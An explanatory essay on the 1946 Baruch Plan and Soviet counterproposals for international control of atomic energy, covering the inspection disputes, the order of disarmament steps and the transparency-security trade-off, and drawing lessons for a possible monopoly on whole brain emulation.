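# Offers to Internationalize a Technology Monopoly, from the Baruch Plan to Brain Emulation

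## What did the United States propose in 1946, and how did the Soviet Union answer?

On 14 June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing that an international authority control atomic energy. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them, dispose of the ones it had and share its knowledge of how to build them once a working system of control was in place. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and setting up control afterwards. Neither side moved far from its position, and the talks reached a dead end in 1948. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which it had been developing all along.

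A technology monopoly is a period in which only one state or group can use a powerful technology. The holder is the party with the monopoly, and a rival is a party that does not have the technology yet. To internationalize a technology is to place it under the ownership, management or control of a body that several states share. The choice between keeping a monopoly and sharing it could come up again with whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but whoever did so first would also have a monopoly that rivals had reason to fear.

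Both American officials and the Soviet delegate expected the American monopoly to be temporary. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, advised in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, records that in October 1945 President Truman took it as a principle of policy that no nation could keep such a monopoly for long. The Soviet delegate told the United Nations in June 1946 that the secret could not stay with one country or group of countries indefinitely, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of his speech.

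### How the question reached the United Nations

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the issue of international control before the atomic bomb existed. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July. In it, Bohr warned of an arms race and asked for a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists. The memorandum did not cover verification, the order of steps, or what would happen to existing plants.

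The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and serious diplomacy began that autumn. On 15 November Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King issued a joint declaration. They promised to share basic science with all nations but to withhold industrial know-how until safeguards existed because, as Wu explains, much of the knowledge needed for peaceful uses is also needed to make a bomb. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission, and conceded that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from producing atomic weapons. Baruch later read out that concession when he presented the American plan.

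The US secretary of state, James Byrnes, took the idea to the foreign ministers' conference in Moscow in December. The Soviet side had put atomic energy last on the agenda, and Byrnes was surprised at how readily it agreed. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, it insisted on only one change, that the commission answer to the Security Council "in matters affecting security". This was a large change because the General Assembly decided by majority and most of its members leaned towards the United States, while in the Security Council the Soviet Union had a veto, the right of each of the five permanent members to block a decision.

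The ministers published their agreement on 27 December, and on 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) without a dissenting vote. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council, plus Canada when it was not on the Council. The Assembly asked the commission to propose ways to exchange basic scientific information, control atomic energy to ensure only peaceful use, eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments, and establish safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". The commission was to proceed by stages, each building confidence for the next. The Assembly did not settle whether control or elimination had to come first, and the United States and the Soviet Union soon took opposite positions on the question.

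### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department to prepare the American position. The committee took on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The central idea of the resulting report came largely from the board's physicist, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. The committee sent the report to Byrnes on 17 March 1946, and it became public later that month.

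The consultants did not think a treaty and inspectors would be enough, since national plants could turn to weapons work too easily. They wanted a new body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own and run the dangerous part of the industry, which was the mining and refining of uranium and thorium and the production of bomb material. States would keep the safe work of doing research and running power stations on "denatured" fuel, which supposedly could not be used in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible, though people believed in it at the time. Even Baruch remarked in June that the public seemed to have overestimated it.

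The Authority would also do its own research, including research on weapons. In their report, quoted in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026), the consultants argued that an agency guarding against warlike uses had to be "in the very forefront of technical competence", because an agency that only enforced rules would not recognize a new threat. They also wanted the Authority's plants spread over several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single state would hold most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

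In a retrospective article, Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation at the UNAEC, wrote that the United States was to give up first its technical know-how, then its installations, then its fissile material, and finally its military laboratories and finished bombs (Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT?*). The consultants deliberately wrote nothing about punishment because, according to the Department of Energy, they did not want terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union.

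### Baruch's version

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present an American plan. Senators trusted him, and he had assured them in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards. Baruch resented the publication of the report, which seemed to make him a "messenger boy", and most of the people who had written it declined to stay on under him, partly to remain free to object.

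He still kept most of their scheme. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an authority with "managerial control or ownership" of all atomic activities that might endanger world security, and with the power to license and inspect the rest. Once an adequate system was in operation, with punishments in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of existing ones under the treaty, and make sure the authority had full information on how to produce atomic energy. Until then, it would tell the commission only what members needed to understand the proposals, and it would disclose more only after ratification.

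In his speech, Baruch wanted the Authority to bring the world's uranium and thorium "under its dominion", with the exact form of control depending on the deposit, but he also wanted as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. Zaidi and Dafoe read the speech as shifting mining and refining from the Authority to private industry, though the text is less definite than that.

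His real addition was enforcement. He listed five offences:

- illegal possession or use of an atomic bomb
- illegal possession or separation of material fit for one
- seizure of a plant belonging to or licensed by the Authority
- wilful interference with the Authority's work
- dangerous projects run without its licence or against its terms

The plan called for penalties that were set in advance and imposed quickly, and it would have barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to shield a violator. Baruch said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

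### Gromyko's answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a draft convention. He recited its terms two years later at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). States would commit never to use atomic weapons, to ban their production and storage, and to destroy all stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention taking effect. A breach would count as a most serious international crime against humanity. Within six months, each state would pass laws with severe penalties for violators.

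A companion resolution would have set up two committees, one on the exchange of scientific information and another on ways of securing compliance, including sanctions. The Soviet proposals included no international authority or inspectorate. Goldschmidt calls the system of national penalties "the very opposite of international inspection", since each state would have policed itself, and he regards the proposal as American disarmament with nothing in return. Gromyko rejected the charge that he relied on national action alone. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he told a private committee meeting at the end of July that the Security Council could act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary. In the same speech he called the American emphasis on inspection greatly exaggerated.

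In his first reply, Gromyko directly attacked only one part of Baruch's speech, the removal of the veto. By July he had told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (14 June 1946) | Gromyko's proposals (19 June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Authority owns and runs mining, refining and production of bomb material; states keep safe activities | Authority owns or manages all dangerous activities and licenses the rest; form of control over mines left open | No international ownership |
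| **Inspection** | Not enough by itself; still needed for licensed national plants | Free access for the Authority's staff; continuous world survey of uranium and thorium | None in the draft convention; a committee to study compliance |
| **Stages** | Know-how, then installations, then fissile material, then laboratories and weapons | Successive stages fixed in the Authority's charter; main disclosures only after ratification | Prohibition first, control afterwards |
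| **Existing bombs** | Transfer to the Authority at the very end | Disposal under the treaty once control works | Destruction within three months of entry into force |
| **Punishment** | Deliberately omitted | Penalties for five listed offences, as immediate and certain as possible | National laws within six months; Security Council sanctions if necessary |
| **Veto** | No provision | No veto to protect violators | Veto stays |

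### The vote and the stalemate

Over the summer the diplomats left the work to a committee of scientists, who reported in October that they had found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technologically unfeasible. Most of their information had come from the United States. The Soviet member called even the committee's conclusion hypothetical, saying that the information behind it was limited and incomplete.

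Baruch then pressed for a decision. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted its first report, built on the American principles, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a newspaper report from the day, lists the ten countries in favor as the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. Gromyko accepted majority rule for the inspectors' day-to-day work, but he would not give up the veto over sanctions. Kihss called the result a triumph for the American plan.

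The commission held the December vote, and its report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Later accounts often confuse the two bodies. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council. The Department of Energy dates it to 31 December, but the UN Security Council's agenda shows that this is the date of the letter that sent the report to the Council.

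The Council debated the report without agreement and in March 1947 sent the problem back to the UN commission. On 11 June 1947 Gromyko added to his earlier position by proposing an International Control Commission with its own inspectors, who would visit mines and plants periodically, check stocks and accounts, and carry out special investigations of suspected violations. Every plant would stay in national hands. Goldschmidt thinks this came close to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept inspection. The majority held to its own plan, and in September the UN commission adopted a second report along the same lines, this time with the Soviet Union voting against.

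By the spring of 1948 the commission had met more than 200 times. It declared an impasse on 17 May, according to Goldschmidt (Wu gives 7 May), and asked to suspend its work. On 22 June nine members of the Security Council voted for a resolution supporting the majority plan. The Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it, and the U.S. State Department (1948) recorded the result as a Soviet veto. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the plan in a non-binding vote of forty to six and told the commission to continue. The commission continued without result until the Assembly let the talks lapse in November 1949.

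The Soviet test had taken place by then. Wu dates it to 23 September 1949, the day Truman announced it, but it happened in August.

### How many bombs were at stake

The United States offered to give up a very small arsenal. Goldschmidt, a participant writing in the 1980s, puts it at about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and about two dozen in mid-1948, though an official count might differ. Zaidi and Dafoe, using published warhead totals, give fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. On either account, the steep growth came around and after the time the commission gave up.

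Even a few bombs mattered a good deal in American planning. The army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and many Americans looked to the new weapon to make up for the missing troops. Goldschmidt argues that having so few bombs was also an advantage for negotiators. The American government could not have hidden a significant number of them, so other countries could have trusted a declaration that none remained. By the time he wrote, the two superpowers had tens of thousands, and he saw no way to check such a declaration.

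## Why was inspection so hard to agree on?

Goldschmidt believed that other countries could have trusted an American declaration that no bombs remained. Checking that nobody else was secretly building one was much harder, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to do it. The American consultants thought that inspectors could not manage it alone and wanted an international body to own the dangerous plants. The Soviet government refused foreign ownership but gradually accepted a limited form of inspection. Political scientists now call the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off, meaning that inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack.

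### Why the consultants distrusted inspectors

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, started from the fact that producing atomic fuel for peaceful use and producing material for a bomb are largely the same process. If every country kept its own atomic industry and promised not to make bombs, only that promise would keep it from using its peaceful plants to make weapons. Because a country could use a bomb without warning, its neighbours would have good reason to doubt the promise. The report argued that this doubt would itself drive countries to start secret programs.

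The consultants began by trying to design a system of inspection. With the help of technical experts from the wartime bomb project, they concluded that inspectors would have to watch every step from ore to weapon, along every possible route, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for just one diffusion plant (a factory that separates out the form of uranium used in bombs). Inspectors would have to check staff of every rank as well as meters and accounts, and know where scientists, technologists and probably students were working.

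Inspectors would also fall behind the science, because a government that wanted to cheat would hide precisely the discoveries that made cheating possible.

The consultants gave even more weight to the human problems. They thought good physicists and engineers would not want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith, and that the job might attract the sort of man who had joined the squads that enforced Prohibition. Large numbers of foreigners with special immunities would be asking questions in mines and factories and picking up industrial secrets, which the consultants expected Americans to find as obnoxious as anyone else would. Every inspection would also amount to an accusation. Foreign ministries and general staffs might tolerate that from each other, but ordinary citizens would find it harder to bear, and sooner or later somebody would bribe, threaten or obstruct an inspector.

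The Acheson-Lilienthal Report unanimously concluded that a ban policed only by inspection offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare". It still treated inspection as a vital part of any system, as long as other measures made the job small enough to be practical.

Some of this was guesswork about morale, and the fears about recruitment look overdone in hindsight. Wu notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which now checks civilian nuclear programs, had professional inspectors by 1972, and that they concentrated more on the processing and use of fuel than on mines. The argument about intent has held up better, because an inspector who finds a working reactor still has to decide what its owner means to do with the output.

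### How ownership would have turned any rival plant into an alarm

The consultants proposed making intent irrelevant. If only the Atomic Development Authority could legally mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation from the day it opened, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. They called such a violation a "red light". The same rule would apply to a reactor that made plutonium, the other bomb material, and seizing or interfering with one of the Authority's plants would be an equally clear signal. Other countries would be warned while the offender still had years of work ahead.

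The dangerous activities were therefore the steps that led towards a bomb, from mining ore to research on atomic explosives. States and companies could still run small research reactors, reactors that produced radioactive materials, and power stations on denatured fuel, under some form of licence from the Authority. The consultants warned that the Authority would have to keep revising the line between safe and dangerous work as the technology changed.

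For this to work, the list of things to control had to be short, and the consultants thought physics kept it short. Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could yield an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Both elements occurred in rich deposits only under special geological conditions, which limited the areas to survey. The whole effort from mine to bomb was also so large that the consultants did not think a country could hide it.

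American mining interests attacked this part of the plan. Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's team, did not believe an authority could manage every source of ore. Baruch's associate Hancock argued that countries which produced uranium as a by-product of other mining would never give up ownership. These objections explain why Baruch spoke of "dominion" over raw materials instead of ownership. The UNAEC's first report went further and stated that the control agency did not have to own mines or ore still in the ground. The plan's geological assumptions also proved unreliable. Wu points out that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

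A more basic limit of ownership was that it removed the need to judge what a plant was for, but an illegal plant or mine could serve as a warning only once someone found it. Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, complained that the consultants had played down the need for inspection, and Conant thought free access for inspectors was vital. John McCloy, another member of Acheson's committee, wondered whether the plan might help open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think talks on atomic energy could settle the basic quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union.

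The Authority would also have brought its own managers and engineers into each country where it ran plants, so ownership would have put roughly as many foreigners on Soviet soil as inspection would.

### Denatured fuel

The division between safe and dangerous work depended heavily on denaturing reactor fuel. The consultants believed the Authority could contaminate the fuel so that it would not readily explode but would still produce power with no essential loss. Reversing the process would be difficult, and other countries would easily notice the attempt. With such fuel, a state could run its own power stations without holding material for a bomb.

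The consultants knew that this claim applied to the technology of 1946 and warned that later developments might make denatured material usable in weapons. The UNAEC's first and second reports allowed for national use of denatured material only if denaturing proved feasible. Wu wrote in 1972 that, after 25 years, nobody had demonstrated the principle in practice.

Denaturing did not become a major issue in the talks, partly because many delegates already doubted it and partly because the Soviet Union objected to the whole plan. If the plan had gone into effect, though, the failure of denaturing would have moved national power stations from the safe list to the dangerous one. The consultants had written that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against a country diverting plutonium from a power reactor. The Authority would therefore have had to own much of each country's future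 electricity supply or rely on the kind of inspection the consultants had rejected.

### What the scientists' committee settled

The sociologist Edward Shils writes in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the UNAEC's Scientific and Technical Committee, with the Soviet delegation's agreement, unanimously reported in October 1946 that control along the lines of the American proposals was technically feasible. The committee's own wording was weaker, since it said only that it had found nothing to make control unfeasible.

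The scientists had answered a narrow question and left open whether governments would let a control agency's staff in. Later that month the Soviet delegate Alexandrov said his country could easily take part in a world inventory of uranium and thorium, because the state owned its minerals. Other delegates asked whether an international body would do the counting. After some delay, Gromyko replied that national control was sufficient.

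Another UNAEC committee, Committee Two, then worked out the safeguards. It wrote that the technical facts made hidden plants much easier to detect, but that searching for them would bring the needs of an international agency into conflict with national sovereignty.

### Why the Soviet Union did not want inspectors

Gromyko's public argument was about sovereignty. In July 1946 he told a UNAEC committee that the proposed inspection was incompatible with it and that the only real method of control was cooperation among the United Nations. In March 1947 he called international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because the control body would interfere in matters that belonged to each state. Soviet speakers also described management by the Authority as a way for American capitalism to dominate their economy.

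Historians and contemporaries have added reasons that no Soviet delegate would have given in public. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who thought the Soviet leaders considered foreign ignorance of their country one of their greatest diplomatic assets. In particular, they were hiding how badly the war had damaged their economy, which might have encouraged a harder line in Washington if it were known. Shils likewise regarded the ban on foreign observers as one of the Soviet Union's main strategic defences.

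Shils also suggested that the Soviet leadership feared the mere presence of foreigners would give citizens ideas about life elsewhere. He thought it may have suspected, too, that the Americans were exaggerating the bomb's power to get agents into the country to study its resources and weak points. Shils was guessing at the thoughts of a closed government in the late 1940s, and his belief that Soviet leaders did not take the bomb seriously now looks wrong. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces documents from Stalin's files, dates Stalin's crash program to build a bomb to August 1945.

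The Soviet refusal to admit inspectors is hard to interpret. The Soviet Union was both protecting its military secrets and building a bomb, and either aim alone would have led it to keep inspectors out.

### What the Soviet Union offered

On 12 October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to warn the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and Lavrentii Beria that their position was weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. Later that month, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

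On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking his disarmament proposals for leaving out international control. He asked to add a fifth point that would establish permanent control within the Security Council system and create "special inspection bodies". Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspection of ordinary arms reductions should be separate, since it would be temporary and atomic inspection would be permanent. This was the first clear Soviet commitment to international inspection, although it did not specify who the inspectors would be or where they could go. According to the Wilson Center commentary, Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

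For a few weeks in early 1947 the Soviet delegation seemed ready to go further. On 18 February Gromyko proposed twelve amendments to the UNAEC's first report, one of which called for international "inspection, supervision and management" of existing plants, which were American, as soon as a convention took effect. On 5 March he attacked international management outright, and ten days later he revised the amendment. When another delegate asked whether inspectors could search for secret plants, he replied that the convention would have to define the scope of inspection.

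The June 1947 proposals for periodic visits and special investigations finally gave some detail. In August the British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, sent Gromyko written questions, and the answers arrived on 5 September. A special investigation could begin on any of three grounds:

- a government's own reports raised suspicion
- the accounts did not match the nuclear fuel on hand
- inspectors reported suspicious activity

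Shils found two gaps in inspection. Inspectors who normally saw only declared plants had little chance of becoming suspicious about undeclared ones. The accounts could also balance while some material went missing, because nobody could determine exactly how much should come out of extraction and separation.

Gromyko also stayed vague about what "periodic" meant. Wu records that the Soviets preferred visits at definite intervals and refused to station inspectors permanently in any country. In his September answers, Gromyko denied that the visits had to come at fixed, regular times, and in 1948 he rejected continuous inspection, arguing that it amounted to management. *Disarmament Negotiations*, an American government chronology, adds that the inspection rights would have remained subject to the veto. American officials thought the plan was mostly about bookkeeping and reports.

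The majority also made some concessions. The UNAEC's second report contained 21 proposals on the rights and limits of inspectors, six of them about searches for hidden plants. Inspectors would need warrants or special consent for some searches, and the report narrowed the range of aerial surveys. Shils considered this the majority's greatest effort to meet Soviet concerns.

Shils blamed the majority for missing an opening that August, when Gromyko began asking to discuss points on which the two sides agreed and showed interest in fixing a quota of atomic activity for each region. The other delegates, tired of Gromyko's reversals, passed a Canadian resolution that declared the Soviet proposals an inadequate basis for control. Shils thought they should have tested the opening even though it would probably have come to nothing.

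By 1948 the two sides agreed that an international staff should check compliance in some form. They still disagreed about when inspection should begin, whether inspectors could stay in a plant, and whether they could look beyond the plants on a government's own list.

### The transparency-security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general explanation for failures of this kind. Arms races are expensive, and two states could in principle save the money by agreeing on the outcome that a race would produce. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't, cannot be the whole story, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trouble lies in what else an inspection reveals.

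Their formal model has two states, one that might arm and one that might monitor it. In each round the monitoring state can take a costly action, such as sanctions, a military build-up or an invasion. Otherwise it offers a division of whatever the two states are disputing. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It then secretly decides whether to try to get a new weapon, at a cost *k* and with probability λ of success. If the attempt succeeds, everyone sees the result. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ, which is at least as high when the arming state has opened itself to monitoring as when it has not. There are no false alarms.

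In a deal, the arming state stays unarmed and receives better terms in return. It has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for good behaviour, drawn from the savings from avoiding conflict. *G* is what the arming state gains if it ends up armed instead of caught and punished. The factor δ, a number below 1, discounts the next round. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the expected penalty, because a cheater loses its reward if the weapon works and everyone sees it, or if the weapon fails and the monitors catch the attempt.

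Solving for τ gives the lowest chance of detection that will keep the arming state honest:

τ = [(λG − k/δ)/S − λ] / (1 − λ)

A deal needs a minimum level of transparency, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It rises with the gain from cheating and falls as the reward for compliance grows. If spies and other outside sources already provide enough transparency, two states can make a deal without inspectors.

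If other states cannot detect cheating from outside, the arming state has to open up to inspection. Inspectors looking for a banned weapon may also learn where its army is weak, which would make an attack or an arms race more attractive to the monitoring state. Past a certain level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The arming state expects this, so it refuses to open that far. A deal is possible only when the openness needed to deter cheating is no more than the arming state can safely allow.

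Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring leaked no military information, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, which need not be perfect, the other side would learn of a violation as quickly as it would have learned of open arming, and could respond just as well. Neither state would lose anything by trying the deal, and both would save the cost of the race. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix extends the main results to the case in which both states can arm.

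The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and on how many unrelated secrets lie close to what inspectors need to see. Small items that states can produce quickly, or that closely resemble civilian goods, need more intrusive checks. This difficulty is common because, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. A closed state whose army runs the plants gives away much more by admitting inspectors than a country with a free press and privately owned plants.

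The Soviet Union of 1946 was a very closed state. The government controlled its plants, and its leaders were trying to hide how badly the war had damaged the country. The United States, which was asking for access, was also the only country with atomic bombs, and it could have used a survey of Soviet industry to choose targets. This does not prove that the trade-off caused the Baruch Plan to fail, but the pattern of offers is consistent with that explanation. The consultants believed that even the most thorough inspection of national plants would not be enough, and the Soviet government would accept no more than visits to plants it had declared.

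### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that inspection is the only way to catch a secret program, and that the holder of a technology will sign an agreement only if the chance of catching one is at least 70%. Inspectors also learn things that would help an attacker, so each 10 percentage points of detection reduces the inspected state's security by 1 unit. If that state will tolerate a loss of at most 5 units, it will accept at most a 50% chance of detection. It would lose 7 units at the 70% the holder needs, so no deal is possible, even if both states would prefer one to an arms race.

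Adding inspectors of the same kind would raise the security risk along with the chance of detection, so it would not help. The table lists some changes that would help.

| Change to the example | Detection needed from inspection | Security cost | Loss tolerated | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 points | 7 units | 5 units | No |
| The holder's own intelligence supplies 20 of the 70 points | 50 points | 5 units | 5 units | Just |
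| Inspectors reveal half as much about other secrets | 70 points | 3.5 units | 5 units | Yes |
| Cheating becomes less dangerous, so the holder needs only 40% | 40 points | 4 units | 5 units | Yes |

The example is simpler than the model. In practice, the security risk from openness need not rise in proportion to the number of visits, since one visit to the wrong building might reveal more than a hundred visits to a mine. Coe and Vaynman also derive the limit on openness from the monitoring state's temptation to break the deal, whereas the example assumes a fixed tolerance.

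### How well the evidence fits

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. In Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the invasion of 2003, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs. He had suspended them by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also handled Saddam's personal security, and inspectors needed to search palaces where he lived. Inspections that cleared him of having weapons would therefore also have helped his enemies reach him.

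Iraq is the paper's most vivid case, but it does not fit the model exactly. The model assumes both sides know how much the inspected state stands to lose from openness. American officials mostly did not know this, and many took Saddam's obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. The failure was therefore partly a misreading, which better information might have corrected without any change in the inspections.

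Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about new ones without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspection, largely because inspectors would have found that its military stocks were dangerously low, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection. Britain was a democracy, but it was hiding weakness, much as Ulam thought the Soviet leaders were after 1945.

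A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but would disclose more American secrets. Talks on a freeze of nuclear forces failed in 1964. A similar negotiation, SALT I, succeeded some years later, and Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which had made it possible to count missile silos from above (second row of the table).

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles sat on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself. The negotiators settled on limited visits and a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

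The same treaty also exposes a weakness in the theory. Part of the change in the 1980s was that Soviet leaders decided their generals were resisting inspection to hide waste and incompetence. If leaders can come to see the same inspections as much less dangerous within a few years, then the severity of the trade-off depends partly on politics. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the share caused by the trade-off could be much smaller.

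### Other explanations

*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, a Perry World House article, argues that adversaries must first be open to a deal in principle, and that only then does it make sense to ask how they could verify one without helping each other's spies. On this view, the inspection dispute of 1946 could have persisted because neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to settle it.

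*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that states pursue in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. Governments often pursue several at once. Coe and Vaynman reply to accounts based on advantage that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. They make a similar argument about domestic politics, that hawks can block treaties only because the trade-off keeps governments from accepting inspections strict enough to satisfy the hawks. This second argument works where inspection was the hawks' real concern, but it is less convincing where they would have found another objection.

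Vaynman herself has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to the New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, which helps explain why agreements appear at some times and not others.

Scholars also dispute whether inspection can ever prove that a country has no secret program. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that it could not do so in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did prove this at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, and no government in power would grant that kind of access.

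Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could escape the trade-off by using a third party that sees everything but reports only whether the inspected state is complying. Emulated inspectors would be one attempt to build such a monitor. Both states would have to trust it to stay impartial and keep everything else it saw secret. The inspectors of 1946 would have worked for an international agency, but the Soviet government expected a hostile majority in the United Nations and had little reason to regard the agency's staff as neutral.

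## Who had to give something up first?

Even if both governments had trusted the inspectors, they would still have had to agree on who gave something up first. The United States had bombs, the plants that made them and the experience of running those plants. The Soviet Union had secrets, above all how much uranium it had and how far its own bomb project had come. The American plans scheduled giving up the bombs late, while Gromyko's put it first. If the agreement had collapsed halfway, either schedule would have protected the side that wrote it and left the other exposed.

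### What to do with the bombs in the meantime

In September 1945, before anyone in Washington had drawn up stages, Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, told Truman that the United States might offer to stop all weapons work if the Soviet Union did the same. According to the Department of Energy, he added that the United States might also impound its existing bombs if the two countries could agree to ban the bomb as a weapon of war. Another memorandum to Truman, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, supported Stimson but proposed instead that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each promise not to use a bomb unless all three agreed.

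A halt would have applied equally to both sides on paper, but in practice it would have stopped the Soviet Union before it built its first bomb, while the United States kept its existing bombs in storage. Stimson presented his plan to the Cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office. The Cabinet was unenthusiastic and spent the meeting discussing whether to share information. In polls that month, about 70% of the public and more than 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets.

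In early November, when Byrnes needed a policy for the meeting with Attlee and Mackenzie King, Vannevar Bush wrote the first detailed plan with stages. All nations would begin by opening their research laboratories to foreign scientists. Next they would exchange practical information, such as how to use atomic energy in industry, and set up an inspection system. Finally they would promise to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the United States would convert its bombs to such purposes, as Zaidi and Dafoe note.

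Byrnes asked Bush and General Groves what the United States would do "with our bombs in the meantime". They answered the next day that the country should keep making bomb material for now. When the talks reached a suitable point, the president could announce that it would build no more bombs and would store the material in bars for future power plants. Inspectors could later confirm that nobody had diverted it. They wrote in their memorandum, also in the papers of the Office of the Historian, that doing this soon might have a "salutary" effect on the world, though it was only one step of many. Their proposal would have given the Soviet Union something early without giving away any secrets, but did not become part of the American plan.

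For the Moscow conference in December, the State Department officials Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky adapted Bush's plan, keeping its stages but allowing work on one to begin before the previous one was complete. But TIME's *International Safety in a Package* reported that the ministers had agreed on four stages, each to be completed before the next began: exchange of basic science, controls to ensure peaceful use, elimination of atomic weapons, and inspection. Senators had warned Byrnes before he left that such a sequence would release far too much information before real safeguards existed. Wu writes that the Soviets accepted the clause on stages mainly in exchange for the commission's close tie to the Security Council.

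The clause, read strictly, covered the order in which the UNAEC would do its own work. Baruch later cited it as the basis for the order in which countries would hand over their plants and weapons. His team also used the word "stages" loosely. At one of its meetings, recorded by the Office of the Historian, Groves distinguished the steps for controlling atomic bombs from a longer sequence in which other weapons would follow. Baruch pointed out at the same meeting that Senators Connally and Vandenberg had been "most emphatic" about proceeding by stages. Any treaty would need the Senate's approval, so he had little freedom to drop the stages.

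### A survey first and the bombs later

Lilienthal's board of consultants did not want to write about stages. In their first draft, they specified only that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Acheson's committee insisted on more. The consultants worried that a schedule would imply distrust of other nations and make the plan look American-made, but they wrote one because they expected that somebody else would if they refused.

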